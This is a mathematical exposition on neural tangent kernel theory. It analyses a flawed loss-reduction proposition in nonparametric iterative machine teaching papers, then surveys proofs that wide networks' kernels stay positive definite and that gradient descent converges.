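Machine learning looks for a function that fits a given set of examples. In machine teaching, a teacher already knows the target function and looks for the examples that will bring a learner to it fastest. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Iterative Machine Teaching*, extended this idea to targets that no short list of parameters describes, such as the brightness of a photograph as a function of position. Their learner changes its function f directly, by functional gradient descent:

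f ← f − (η/N) Σᵢ gᵢK(xᵢ, ·).

Here K is a fixed kernel and gᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the output f(xᵢ). Each example adds a multiple of K(xᵢ, ·) to f, with a coefficient proportional to gᵢ. The greedy version uses only the examples at which f is furthest from the target.

The 2024 paper applies the method to implicit neural representations, which are networks that each learn a single signal, for instance by mapping a pixel's coordinates to its brightness. Training changes a network's function only through its parameters, so the theory has two parts. According to one theorem, the NTK converges during training to the fixed "canonical" kernel of functional gradient descent. A proposition then bounds the fall in loss for that kernel.

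### The proposition

The loss is now an average, L = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(uᵢ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The vector g lists the derivatives of the individual losses, so the gradient of L with respect to the outputs is g/N, and a functional gradient step changes the outputs to

u′ = u − (η/N)Kg.

Suppose that each ℓᵢ is convex and Lipschitz-smooth with constant τ, that no kernel value exceeds ζ (the two later papers write γ), and that η ≤ 1/(2τζ). The proposition, called "sufficient loss reduction", states that the loss then falls by at least

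(ηζ/2) ḡ²,

where ḡ is the mean of the gᵢ. Zhang and colleagues write the left-hand side as a time derivative, but their proof compares the loss before and after a step.

The form of this expression is suspicious because ζ is only an upper limit. Any larger number is also an upper limit, and a larger ζ gives a larger fall. If η is small enough, we can set ζ = 1/(2τη), and the stated fall becomes ḡ²/(4τ). This no longer depends on the kernel or the step size, so arbitrarily small steps would have to lower the loss by the same amount.

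### The proof

The proof starts from convexity. If g′ lists the derivatives after the step, then

L(u′) − L(u) ≤ (1/N) g′ᵀ(u′ − u) = −(η/N²) g′ᵀKg.

To replace g′ by g, Zhang and colleagues complete the square. With d = g′ − g,

−g′ᵀKg = −¾ gᵀKg + dᵀKd − (g′ − ½g)ᵀK(g′ − ½g).

Because K is positive definite, the last term is never positive, and dropping it gives

L(u′) − L(u) ≤ −(3η/4N²) gᵀKg + (η/N²) dᵀKd.

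The proof is correct up to this point. Smoothness limits the size of each entry of d to at most τ times the distance that the corresponding output moved. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace d with τ(u′ − u), which equals −(τη/N)Kg. This replacement is exact for the squared loss but can fail for other losses, because shrinking the entries of d does not always make dᵀKd smaller. For example, with K = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], changing d from (1, −1) to (1, 0) raises dᵀKd from 0.4 to 1.

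Finally, the proof replaces K throughout with the matrix whose entries all equal ζ. Then gᵀKg = ζ(Σᵢ gᵢ)² = ζN²ḡ², so the first term becomes −¾ηζḡ² and the second becomes η³τ²ζ³ḡ². The step-size condition makes the second term at most ¼ηζḡ², which leaves the stated decrease of ½ηζḡ².

This replacement has two faults. First, gᵀKg can exceed ζ(Σᵢ gᵢ)² even when every entry of K is at most ζ. For example, if K is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, ζ = 1 and g = (1, −1), then gᵀKg = 2 but ζ(Σᵢ gᵢ)² = 0. Under the same limit on K, the inequality gᵀKg ≤ ζ(Σᵢ gᵢ)² does hold when all the gᵢ have the same sign. But it fails for some g whenever K is positive definite and N is at least 2, because some nonzero g has entries that sum to zero, which makes the right side zero while gᵀKg is positive.

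The proof also bounds gᵀKg in the wrong direction. In the first term gᵀKg has a minus sign, so an upper bound on the whole expression requires a lower bound on gᵀKg. Zhang and colleagues use an upper bound instead, and so assume that the kernel is as large as the limit allows, although it may be almost zero.

### A counterexample with three examples

Take N = 3, let K be the identity matrix, and let the loss on each example be ½(f − y)². Then ζ = τ = 1, and η = ½ satisfies the step-size condition. If every residual is 1, then ḡ = 1 and the proposition implies that the loss falls by at least 0.25. But each output moves by η/N = 1/6, so each residual drops to 5/6. The average loss falls from 1/2 to 25/72, a decrease of 11/72, or about 0.153.

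The proposition is still false if it is read as a statement about the rate of decrease, because the initial rate is (η/N²) gᵀKg = 1/6, which is also below 0.25. All the gᵢ have the same sign here, so the first fault has no effect, and the wrong direction alone makes the result false.

The gap grows with the number of examples. For N = 100 the proposition still gives 0.25, but each residual falls only to 0.995 and the loss falls by about 0.005. With an identity kernel, each example affects only its own output, and averaging the loss divides its contribution to the step by N. The stated fall would be right if every entry of K equalled ζ, because each example would then change all the outputs equally. But such a kernel does not distinguish between any two inputs, and its λmin is zero.

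Zhang and colleagues use the proposition to conclude that training converges. That would not follow even if the bound were true, because ḡ can be zero while the errors are large. For example, under the squared loss, ḡ = 0 for an image that is too bright in one half and too dark by the same amount in the other, so the bound guarantees no decrease in the loss.

### What the same assumptions do give

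The correct part of the proof leads to a valid bound if we keep gᵀKg instead of replacing it. Smoothness gives ‖d‖ ≤ (τη/N)‖Kg‖. Since dᵀKd ≤ λmax‖d‖² and ‖Kg‖² ≤ λmax gᵀKg,

dᵀKd ≤ (τηλmax/N)² gᵀKg.

Since λmax ≤ Nζ, the step-size condition limits the factor (τηλmax/N)² to ¼. Putting this into the inequality above gives

L(u′) ≤ L(u) − (η/2N²) gᵀKg.

This bound holds for every convex loss with smoothness constant τ, under the original limit on η. In the counterexample it guarantees a fall of 1/12, or about 0.083, which is less than the actual fall of 0.153. The standard one-step bound raises the coefficient from ½ to ¾, does not require convexity, and guarantees a decrease whenever η is below 2/(τζ) and gᵀKg is positive.

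To get back to an expression in ḡ, we need λmin. Since gᵀKg ≥ λmin‖g‖² and ‖g‖² ≥ Nḡ², the loss falls by at least

(η/2)(λmin/N) ḡ².

The corrected bound has the same form as the published one, with λmin/N in place of ζ. The smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed the average diagonal entry of K, which is at most ζ, so the corrected constant is smaller by a factor of at least N. One of the images in the 2024 paper has 512 × 512 pixels, so for that image the factor is at least 262,144. For most g, the bound with gᵀKg is much tighter than the one with λmin.

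### Does the tangent kernel converge to a canonical kernel?

Even the repaired bound describes functional gradient descent with a fixed kernel. To apply it to a network, Zhang and colleagues rely on their theorem that the network's NTK, K_θ, converges to the canonical kernel K as training time goes to infinity. They write the change in the network's function in two ways, once with K_θ and a remainder and once with K, and set the two equal. Rearranging gives

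−(η/N) Σᵢ gᵢ[K(xᵢ, ·) − K_θ(xᵢ, ·)] = remainder.

They then argue that g goes to zero because the loss is convex in the outputs, and that the remainder goes to zero faster than g. They conclude that every difference K(xᵢ, ·) − K_θ(xᵢ, ·) must vanish.

Setting the two expressions equal already assumes that the network follows functional gradient descent with the kernel K, which is what the theorem is meant to prove. The proof also assumes that training succeeds, so using the theorem to prove convergence would be circular. Convexity in the outputs does not ensure success, because training changes the outputs only through the parameters. From some starting points, the two-parameter network x₁x₂ of the previous section converges to the origin, where g is −1.

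Even if g does vanish, the equation restricts only one weighted sum of the kernel differences. With g = (1, 1), the matrices [[3, 0], [0, 3]] and [[2, 1], [1, 2]] both give Kg = (3, 3), so the outputs move the same way under either kernel. The two products stay equal as g shrinks towards zero along the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues object that Jacot and colleagues apply the chain rule directly and so leave out a remainder caused by the network's nonlinearity. A finite step does have such a remainder, but under gradient flow the chain rule is exact for any differentiable network, so Zhang and colleagues appear to have confused the two.

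The limit also depends on where training starts, not only on the loss and the training set. From a start with x₁ = x₂ > 0, gradient flow takes the network x₁x₂ to (1, 1), where the kernel is 2. From (2, 0), it preserves x₁² − x₂² = 4 and reaches a perfect fit where the kernel is √20, or about 4.47. Even if the limit were unique, a statement about infinite training time could not justify using K at the first step, and the proposition is meant to apply at every step.

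Zhang and colleagues compared parameter descent with functional descent on a small problem, fitting sin x at 100 points with a four-layer network. The two learned functions stayed close to each other. They used the network's own NTK after 5,000 iterations as the canonical kernel. The experiment is evidence that one fixed kernel can describe most of this training run, but it cannot show that the NTK converges to an independently defined kernel, because they took the kernel from the network.

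### How the bound changed after 2023

The original lemma concerns one example at a time. Zhang and colleagues state that a step on example x lowers the loss by at least (η/2)S if η ≤ 1/(2LM). Here S is the square of the functional gradient's value at x, L is now a smoothness constant, and M is an upper limit on the kernel. M appears in the condition on the step size η but not in the lower bound on the decrease.

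The proof completes the same square, with numbers in place of vectors. It uses M only in the positive term, where the argument needs an upper limit, so it does not apply the bound in the wrong direction. But it has a smaller gap, because it treats the functional gradient's value at x as equal to the derivative of the loss. That value is the derivative times K(x, x), so this requires K(x, x) = 1. The paper's experiments used a Gaussian-shaped kernel that satisfies this condition. For other kernels the lemma can fail. With K(x, x) = 4 and the loss ½(f − y)², the smoothness constant of the functional gradient is 4 and the largest permitted η is 1/32. From a residual of 1, the lemma gives a fall in the loss of 0.25, but the actual fall is about 0.117.

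The lemma also doesn't cover the loss on the other examples. Suppose two examples each have K(x, x) = 1, the kernel value between them is 0.8, and their residuals are 1 and 0. A step on the first example with η = ½ lowers that example's loss from 0.5 to 0.125 but raises the second example's loss from 0 to 0.08. The proof of the 2023 convergence theorem adds up the decreases from successive steps as if they were all in the same loss, which is wrong when the teacher changes examples.

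The 2024 proof moved from one example to N by turning the kernel value K(x, x) into a matrix that appears in both terms, and applied the upper limit to both. Zhang and colleagues repeat the argument uncorrected in the graph paper, almost line by line, with τ and γ as the constants. The 2026 proposition in the attention paper averages over both the examples and the positions in each sequence. For sequences of length one, it reduces to the 2024 inequality, so the same three-example calculation contradicts it.

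### The timing experiments

The experiments in these papers test whether training on selected examples saves time, so the false inequality does not invalidate them. Selection might save time for a simple reason. Suppose K is the identity, the loss is squared, and a step averages over k selected examples. To first order, the average loss over all N examples falls by η/N times the mean squared error of the selected ones. Choosing the examples with the largest errors maximises this decrease. The published bound would not lead to the same choice, because it depends on ḡ, in which large errors of opposite sign cancel.

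When the kernel between different examples is nonzero, a step on the example with the largest error can raise the average loss. For instance, suppose three examples have K(x, x) = 1, kernel values of 0.8 between them, and residuals (1, −0.9, −0.9). A step on the first example alone with η = 0.1 changes the residuals to (0.9, −0.98, −0.98) and raises the average loss from about 0.437 to 0.455.

Zhang and colleagues measured reductions in training time of 31.63% for audio, 38.88% for images and 35.54% for 3D shapes. Fit quality changed little. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of accuracy, fell from 48.38 to 48.15 decibels for audio and rose from 36.09 to 36.97 for images. These runs used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step using past gradients, but the proposition is about plain gradient descent.

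The time saved depended on the schedule. The method began with the 20% of pixels with the largest errors, raised the share in stages to 92%, and chose new pixels less and less often. On a single photograph this took 211 seconds, compared with 345 without selection. Choosing new pixels at every iteration took 468 seconds, because ranking the errors requires running the network on every pixel. A schedule that instead went from all the pixels down to 20%, choosing new ones more and more often, took only 225 seconds but lowered the average accuracy on eight photographs by more than 2 decibels.

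For graph networks, Zhang and colleagues reported reductions between 26.15% and 47.30% across six datasets and two selection methods, with similar test performance. Here too, most of the saving seems to come from processing fewer examples. On QM9, a dataset of small molecules, ordinary training on all the data took 9,655 seconds. A run that began with 5% of the data took 6,392 seconds, and one that began with 80% took 14,082.

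The attention paper reports the smallest reductions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three language models of about 7 billion parameters, with an average reduction of 13.01% according to their abstract but 12.78% according to their results section. Scores on mathematics and coding tests rose slightly. They also trained a vision transformer from scratch, which took 980 minutes with selection and 1,234 without, a reduction of 20.58%.

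Zhang and colleagues also varied how examples were chosen for the vision model, which separates the effect of using less data from the effect of using harder data. Under one schedule, random selection took 966 minutes and reached 88.6% accuracy on an image classification test. Sampling that favoured examples with high loss took 995 minutes and reached 92.1%, compared with 92.2% for ordinary training. Loss-based sampling therefore saved no more time than random selection, but it prevented most of the drop in accuracy from using less data. Under the schedule they adopted, always taking the hardest examples, as the greedy theory recommends, gave 91.4% on the same test, and sampling gave 92.3%. On a test of dividing images into labelled regions, the scores were 48.4 and 52.6. They chose sampling for the final method.

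## Proofs that a wide network's kernel starts and stays positive definite

The corrected bound of the last section guarantees progress only if λmin is positive, and the convergence proof for PL* requires λmin to stay above a fixed level throughout training. One can prove both for wide networks with random initial parameters. The infinite-width kernel matrix is positive definite on suitable data, and a wide finite network's kernel is close to it at random initialisation. During training the loss falls geometrically, so the parameters do not move far, and the kernel changes little and stays positive definite. As it stands, this argument is circular, because the loss falls geometrically only if the kernel stays positive definite.

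Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, give the proof in a simple setting. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x).

The weights wᵣ start as standard Gaussian vectors. The output weights aᵣ are random signs, +1 or −1, and stay fixed during training. The inputs have length 1, and the loss is the squared loss. A neuron is active on x if wᵣ·x is positive. The kernel value for two inputs x and x′ is their inner product x·x′ times the fraction of neurons active on both.

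### Positive definiteness at infinite width

As m grows, this fraction approaches a probability. If θ is the angle between x and x′ in radians, a random neuron is active on both with probability (π − θ)/2π, so the limiting kernel is

K∞(x, x′) = cos θ · (π − θ)/2π.

The kernel's matrix on the training inputs has diagonal entries of ½ and smallest eigenvalue λ₀. Du and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive if no two inputs are parallel, which for inputs of length 1 rules out duplicates and exact opposites.

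For any coefficients vᵢ, the quantity vᵀK∞v is the average, over random neurons w, of the squared length of a sum. The sum adds the vectors vᵢxᵢ over the inputs on which w is active. When w crosses the plane w·xᵢ = 0, the sum jumps by vᵢxᵢ, and no other term jumps there unless another input is parallel to xᵢ. So if no two inputs are parallel, the sum can be zero for almost every w only if every vᵢ is zero, which makes K∞ positive definite.

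The theorem of Jacot and colleagues for distinct inputs on the sphere covers deeper networks and any Lipschitz activation that is not a polynomial. A polynomial activation does not work because it makes the network's output a polynomial of limited degree in x, however wide the network is. For example, with the identity activation and no biases, the rank of K is at most d, the number of input coordinates, so λmin = 0 for any d + 1 examples.

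A positive λ₀ can still be tiny. For two inputs at an angle θ of at most 90 degrees, λ₀ = ½ − cos θ · (π − θ)/2π. This is 0.5 at a right angle, 0.018 at 0.1 radians and 0.0016 at 0.01 radians. For small angles it is close to θ/2π, because only a fraction θ/π of the neurons are active on one input and not the other. With a smooth activation, λ₀ shrinks faster, like θ². Adding more examples cannot raise λ₀ above its value for the closest pair, so one pair of near-duplicates makes it small for the whole training set.

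A pair of near-duplicate inputs often does little harm in practice. The eigenvector with the small eigenvalue is close to (1, −1) on the pair and zero elsewhere. If both inputs have the same target, the network's errors on them are almost equal, so the residual has almost no component in that direction. The bound with gᵀKg accounts for this, but the proofs in this section use λ₀.

### From infinite width to a random finite network

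Each entry of the initial kernel matrix is an average over m independent neurons, so it typically differs from its limit by about 1/√m. These errors form an N × N matrix, whose eigenvalues are at most N times its largest entry in absolute value. Du and colleagues conclude that if m is at least a constant times (N²/λ₀²) log(N/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the initial kernel matrix is within λ₀/4 of its limit, so its smallest eigenvalue is at least ¾λ₀.

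The limit at initialisation also holds for non-Gaussian weights. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, allows any weight distribution with mean zero, variance one and enough finite moments, in a fully connected network of any fixed depth with a Lipschitz activation. The network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution at a rate of 1/√width. Because the constants are explicit, the result also covers networks whose depth grows with the width, but no faster than the cube root of the width's logarithm.

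This theorem is about the outputs at initialisation, but part of it also helps bound λmin. In the recursion of the background section, the tangent kernel is the covariance Σ of the outputs plus a positive semidefinite term from the lower layers, so a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of Σ also holds for the kernel. Celli derives an explicit lower bound on the determinant of the limiting covariance matrix. The bound requires the covariance matrix after one hidden layer to be invertible and the activation's average slope to be nonzero in the later layers, which excludes even functions such as |z|. The resulting bound on the smallest eigenvalue can go to zero as the depth increases.

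### How far the neurons move and how much the kernel drifts

Suppose that λmin has stayed at or above λ₀/2 up to time t under gradient flow. Then the squared length of the residual r = u − y is at most e^(−λ₀t) times its initial value ‖r₀‖². Each neuron moves at a speed of at most √(N/m) ‖r‖, because every example contributes at most |rᵢ|/√m. Adding up these speeds over all time gives a finite distance:

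‖wᵣ(t) − wᵣ(0)‖ ≤ 2√N ‖r₀‖/(λ₀√m).

(Du and colleagues omit the factor of 2, which does not affect how the width scales.) The wider the network, the less each neuron has to move.

To bound the drift, suppose that no neuron has moved further than R. The kernel can change only if some neurons switch between active and inactive on a training input. A neuron can switch on xᵢ only if |wᵣ·xᵢ| was below R at the start. Since wᵣ·xᵢ starts as a standard normal number, this has probability at most about 0.8R. Each kernel entry depends on two inputs, so on average it changes by at most about 1.6R. Summing over all N² entries and applying Markov's inequality, Du and colleagues find that with probability at least 1 − δ no eigenvalue moves by more than about 1.6N²R/δ. This is at most λ₀/4 if

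R ≤ 0.157 δλ₀/N²,

and λmin then stays at or above λ₀/2.

The bound on movement assumes that the kernel has stayed positive definite, and the bound on drift assumes that the neurons have moved little. A first-exit argument removes this circularity. Suppose some neuron eventually travels a distance R, and consider the first time this happens. Until then, every neuron is within R of its start, so λmin is at least λ₀/2 and the movement bound is valid. But if m is large enough, that bound is smaller than R, so the neuron cannot have travelled that far. Therefore no neuron ever travels a distance R, and both bounds hold for all time.

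Comparing the two distances shows how large m must be:

m > 163 N⁵‖r₀‖²/(λ₀⁴δ²).

For two perpendicular inputs, λ₀ = 0.5. With ‖r₀‖² = 2 and δ = 0.01, the condition requires about 1.7 billion neurons to fit these two examples. Reducing the angle between two inputs from 0.1 to 0.01 radians makes λ₀ about 11 times smaller and the required width about 16,500 times larger.

### The theorem for finite steps

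Du and colleagues prove the same result for gradient descent with a constant step size. They assume inputs of length 1, bounded targets and λ₀ > 0. If the width is at least of order N⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) and the step size η is at most of order λ₀/N², then with probability at least 1 − δ, after every number of steps k,

‖u(k) − y‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ₀/2)ᵏ ‖u(0) − y‖².

The sixth power of N comes from the condition above, because ‖r₀‖² is at most of order N/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

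The proof uses induction instead of the first-exit argument, as in the convergence proof for PL*, but applies it to each neuron separately. If the inequality holds up to step k, no neuron has moved further than 4√N‖r₀‖/(λ₀√m). If this bound is less than R, the kernel is still positive definite and the next step shrinks the residual by the required factor.

The theorem permits a much smaller step than a fixed kernel would. The eigenvalues of K∞ add up to N/2, so λmax is at most N/2 and the one-step bound allows any η below 4/N. The theorem's limit is smaller by a factor of order N/λ₀, because Du and colleagues bound the squared change in the outputs by η²N²‖r‖² and require this to be small compared with the worst-case progress, ηλ₀‖r‖². As in the theorem of Hirsch and Pichi, λ₀ enters the step-size limit as well as the rate. Halving the loss therefore takes on the order of N²/λ₀² steps, which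 for 1,000 examples and λ₀ = 0.1 is 10⁸ before constants.

The theorem improves on earlier results in two ways. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant only over a fixed time interval and in the infinite-width limit. Li and Liang proved convergence for finite ReLU networks, but the width they required grew with the desired final accuracy, while the width Du and colleagues require does not depend on it. Du and colleagues also show that gradient flow converges at the same rate when it trains both layers, though the required width gains a logarithmic factor.

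Their experiments used 1,000 random points on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, with random targets. Over 100 steps, wider networks converged faster, fewer of their neurons switched, and the neuron that moved furthest moved less. These trends agree with the proof but do not test the width it requires, which is far too large to train.

### ReLU's kinks and deeper networks

The one-step bound for smooth networks relied on a limit γ on the second derivatives. ReLU has no such limit because its slope jumps at zero. If a neuron's input crosses zero during a step, the linear prediction for that neuron can be wrong by an amount proportional to the distance moved rather than its square.

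In a wide network, however, only a small fraction of neurons cross zero in a small step. Suppose the inputs to the neurons are standard normal numbers and a step raises all of them by h. A fraction of about 0.4h become active. Their errors range from 0 to h and average about h/2, so the average error over all neurons is about 0.2h². With h = 0.01, only 0.4% of the neurons cross, and the average error is 0.00002. Averaged over many neurons, the kinks therefore behave like ordinary curvature, which also produces an error proportional to h².

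A step could also mainly affect the neurons that are close to zero, so a proof must allow for that worse case. Du and colleagues separate the neurons that might switch from those that cannot, and treat the first group's contribution as an error. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) uses a condition called semi-smoothness, which also works for deep networks. It resembles the descent lemma but has an extra term proportional to the distance moved. Near a random initialisation, the coefficient is small enough that the decrease along the gradient outweighs this term.

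Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume that every two inputs are at least a distance s apart, instead of assuming a positive λ₀. They prove that if the width of an L-layer ReLU network is at least a certain polynomial in N, L and 1/s, gradient descent reaches any loss ε in a number of steps that is log(1/ε) times a polynomial in the same quantities. Their proof also covers random batches, convolutional and residual networks, and other Lipschitz-smooth losses. For classification, where common losses have no finite minimiser, they prove that the network eventually classifies every training example correctly.

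Allen-Zhu and colleagues criticise a concurrent proof by Du and other co-authors for deep networks because its running time depends on 1/λmin. That proof shows that λmin is positive for distinct inputs but not how small it can be. For two close inputs a distance s apart and one hidden ReLU layer, the formula above gives λ₀ as about s/2π. With many inputs and layers, a bound in terms of s is more informative because we can measure s directly. However, the bound Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove involves a very large polynomial. They acknowledge that it may not apply to practical networks, and attribute most of the polynomial's size to their worst-case treatment of the kinks.

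### Reducing the required width

Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, note that earlier proofs for deep networks could require the width to grow as fast as N²⁴. They obtain a milder condition by proving a larger lower bound on the gradient, which makes the loss fall faster, and by estimating more accurately how far the parameters move. The kernel can change less when the parameters stay closer to their starting values.

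Networks with one hidden layer need far fewer parameters. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, prove geometric convergence for smooth activations once the number of parameters exceeds the square of the number of examples, which is about a million parameters for 1,000 examples. They observe that in practice networks often fit their data with only a constant factor more parameters than examples, far fewer than the proof requires.

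*Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) lowers the required width to less than the square of the number of examples, with both layers training at once. Its convergence theorem still has two width conditions, which correspond to the steps above. One makes the random matrices concentrate, and the other keeps gradient descent close to its starting point.

### Why curvature shrinks with width

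For smooth activations, a bound on the network's second derivatives limits how far the kernel can drift. With one hidden layer, the norm of the second-derivative matrix shrinks like 1/√m, as shown in the background section. Liu and colleagues prove the same rate for deeper networks, up to logarithmic factors.

The influence of each neuron in a hidden layer, meaning how strongly the output depends on it, is one entry of a vector. Liu and colleagues show that the length of this vector controls the gradient, while its largest entry controls the second derivatives. If each of m neurons has an influence of 1/√m, the vector has length 1 and its largest entry is 1/√m. As the network grows wider, the gradient therefore keeps its size while the second derivatives shrink toward zero.

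A narrow layer breaks this pattern. If only four neurons carry the signal and their influences form a vector of norm 1, at least one influence has magnitude ½ or more, however wide the other layers are. A non-linear output also breaks it. If the network returns φ(f) instead of f, its second-derivative matrix contains the term φ″(f)∇f∇fᵀ, where ∇f is the gradient of f with respect to the parameters. This term has norm |φ″(f)| ‖∇f‖², which does not shrink with width.

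Liu and colleagues construct wide networks with a non-linear output for which gradient descent provably succeeds, even though the kernel changes during training by an amount that does not vanish as width grows.

The 1/√m scaling also turns the drift condition from the derivation into a width requirement. That condition was γ ≤ λ₀²/(16λmax‖r₀‖), where λ₀ was the initial λmin and γ was at most √N times the largest second-derivative norm of a single output. If this norm is c/√m, the condition becomes

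m ≥ 256 c²Nλmax²‖r₀‖²/λ₀⁴.

Since λmax can be of order N and ‖r₀‖² usually is, the width must be of order N⁴/λ₀⁴ in the worst case, compared with N⁶/λ₀⁴ in the ReLU theorem. For the earlier 2 × 2 example, with eigenvalues 0.2 and 1.8, ‖r₀‖ = 1 and c = 1, the required width is about a million neurons.

### Lazy training by scaling the output

A network of fixed width can also train with a nearly constant kernel if its output is multiplied by a large number α. A small change in the parameters then produces a large change in the output, so the network can fit the data before its Jacobian changes much. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, who introduced the term lazy training, proved that this works for any model whose Jacobian is Lipschitz continuous.

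Boix-Adserà and Littwin (2023), in *Tight conditions for when the NTK approximation is valid*, determine how large α has to be. They compare a scaled model αh with its linear approximation around the initial parameters, training both under gradient flow with the squared loss and slowing the clock by a factor of α². Let R₀ be the initial loss and B the Lipschitz constant of the Jacobian of h. At time T, the outputs of the two models differ by at most

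6TBR₀/α.

The earlier bound of Chizat and colleagues grows as T²/α. If all the other constants are 1, keeping the difference below 0.1 until T = 100 requires α = 100,000 under the earlier bound and α = 6,000 under the new one. Boix-Adserà and Littwin also construct a one-parameter model for which the difference grows in proportion to T/α until it is comparable to √R₀, so no general bound can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor.

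Part of the improvement comes from a better estimate of how far the parameters move. Under gradient flow, the squared speed of the parameters, integrated over time, cannot exceed the total fall in loss. The distance moved is therefore at most √(TR₀)/α, whereas the earlier estimate grew in proportion to T.

The theorem does not apply to ReLU, which lacks the required smoothness. It also does not prove that training converges, because it compares two models without showing that either fits the data. The linear model fits every set of targets only if λmin is positive at the start.

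Liu and colleagues object that output scaling does not explain why ordinary wide networks have a constant kernel. Ordinary networks start with a nonzero output, and multiplying that output by α makes the initial error grow with α. Boix-Adserà and Littwin treat width as a form of scaling. A two-layer network of width m in the usual NTK scaling is √m times a network with a smaller output, so α = √m, and the difference from the linear model is of order T/√m. The two accounts are compatible in this case because the smaller network's initial output shrinks like 1/√m, so multiplying it by √m leaves an initial error of constant size.

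### A computer-checked proof

These proofs combine results about random matrices, differential equations and eigenvalues, and an error in one constant can invalidate the final bound on the width. In *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, Zhu (2026) used AI assistance to write the whole argument in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from definitions and earlier results.

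The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, the usual 1/√m scaling and the squared loss. Training changes the weights of both layers but not the biases. The activation must be bounded, with a bounded and Lipschitz continuous derivative, and Lean verifies these conditions for tanh. The neurons start in pairs that are identical except for their output weights, which are +1 and −1. The two neurons in each pair cancel, so the initial output is exactly zero and the initial residual is −y.

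Let λ₀ now be a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of this network's average initial kernel matrix. If m satisfies explicit conditions, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gradient flow exists, is unique and satisfies

‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖² e^(−λ₀t/2)

at all times. The rate is half that of Du and colleagues because Zhu's proof allows the kernel to lose more. The initial kernel may have a smallest eigenvalue of only λ₀/2, and drift may halve it again, to λ₀/4. With λ₀ = 0.06, the bound guarantees that the loss falls to a hundredth of its initial value by about t = 154.

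Lean checks the concentration of the initial kernel, the equation dr/dt = −Kr, the limits on movement and drift, and the existence and uniqueness of the flow, which informal proofs usually assume. An earlier version assumed the bound on movement, but the final version derives it with a first-exit argument, so it also covers the circular part of the proof.

The positivity of λ₀ remains an assumption. Zhu cites, but does not formalise, theorems that prove it for Gaussian weights, zero biases and non-parallel inputs. It can fail for other starting distributions. For example, if all the weights and biases of the hidden tanh neurons start at zero, the kernel matrix is the matrix of inner products of the inputs, which is singular whenever there are more examples than input coordinates.

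Zhu calculated the required widths for tanh networks with random inputs of length 1, δ = 0.01 and ‖y‖² = N. Each range gives the widths for the median and the smallest λ₀ from ten draws of the inputs.

| | 16 examples, 8 coordinates | 32 examples, 16 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated λ₀, range over ten draws | 0.048–0.066 | 0.054–0.086 |
| Width for the initial kernel | 1.8–2.7 × 10⁸ | 3.9–9.0 × 10⁸ |
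| Width to limit drift | 2.5–5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0–5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

At the median λ₀, the theorem therefore needs about 2.5 quadrillion neurons to guarantee that a network fits 16 examples. Nearly all of this comes from the drift condition. In Zhu's setting, the formulas in the Lean code reduce it to

m > (672N²/λ₀²)²,

which has the same N⁴/λ₀⁴ scaling as the curvature argument. Zhu acknowledges that these widths are far beyond practical ones. They are sufficient, not necessary, and the huge constant reflects several worst cases multiplied together. Measurements of how much kernels drift in real networks are a separate matter.

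Writing the proof in Lean also showed that the concentration step requires more width than necessary, because the standard argument replaces the variance of the random matrices with a crude upper bound. With a more accurate estimate, the width needed to bring the initial kernel within 0.3 of its average falls from about 400,000 to a median of about 8,900 for 16 examples, and by a factor of about 100 for 32 examples. Zhu has not yet added this improvement to the main theorem, and it would not reduce the total width, because the drift condition requires a much larger width.

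Zhu also finds that the norm of the network's second derivatives depends on how one measures the distance between two sets of parameters. If the distance is the largest change in any neuron, the norm can be of order √m, because moving every neuron by 1 changes m terms of size 1/√m, which can add up to √m. In the Euclidean norm, the same move has a squared length of order m, and dividing √m by m gives 1/√m. Zhu concludes that a proof can show that the network becomes linear at rate 1/√m if it uses the Euclidean norm, but not if it uses the largest change.

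This conclusion depends on combining the √m curvature with a bound on movement that does not shrink with width. But Zhu's own theorem shows that each neuron moves by at most a constant times 1/√m. The error of the linear approximation is proportional to the curvature times the squared movement, and √m × (1/√m)² is again 1/√m. Either norm therefore works if one measures movement and curvature in the same norm and uses the best available bound for each.

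The Lean theorem applies to gradient flow, so it does not give a safe step size. A version for finite steps would also have to control the error that the network's curvature adds at each step, as Du and colleagues do by induction for ReLU networks.

### Infinitely deep and wide transformers

The results so far concern fully connected, convolutional or residual networks, and most of them keep the network close to its linear approximation. Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026), in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, study a transformer with a continuum of attention layers, each with infinitely many heads. They average over the heads, which scales their sum by 1/width instead of 1/√width. Under this mean-field scaling, the parameters can move substantially and the network can learn features. To make the analysis tractable, they fix the key matrix, one of the three matrices in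 each attention head, and add a bias to the query matrix.

Each attention layer has its own tangent kernel. Barboni and colleagues average the smallest eigenvalues of these kernels over the network's depth. If this average stays above some λ > 0 throughout training and the parameters do not grow too large, then under gradient flow the loss after time t is at most e^(−Cλt/N) times its initial value, for some constant C. This is the PL argument with λ in place of λmin. They note that the condition is hard to guarantee in advance, but that one could check it numerically during training.

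A second theorem requires a condition only at the start of training. Let λ₀ now be the depth-averaged smallest eigenvalue of the part of the kernel that comes from the value matrices, which enter each attention head linearly. If λ₀ is positive and the initial loss is below a constant times λ₀³/N³, gradient flow converges geometrically to a global minimum. The small initial loss keeps the path short enough that the kernel stays positive definite, which the earlier proofs ensure with a large width.

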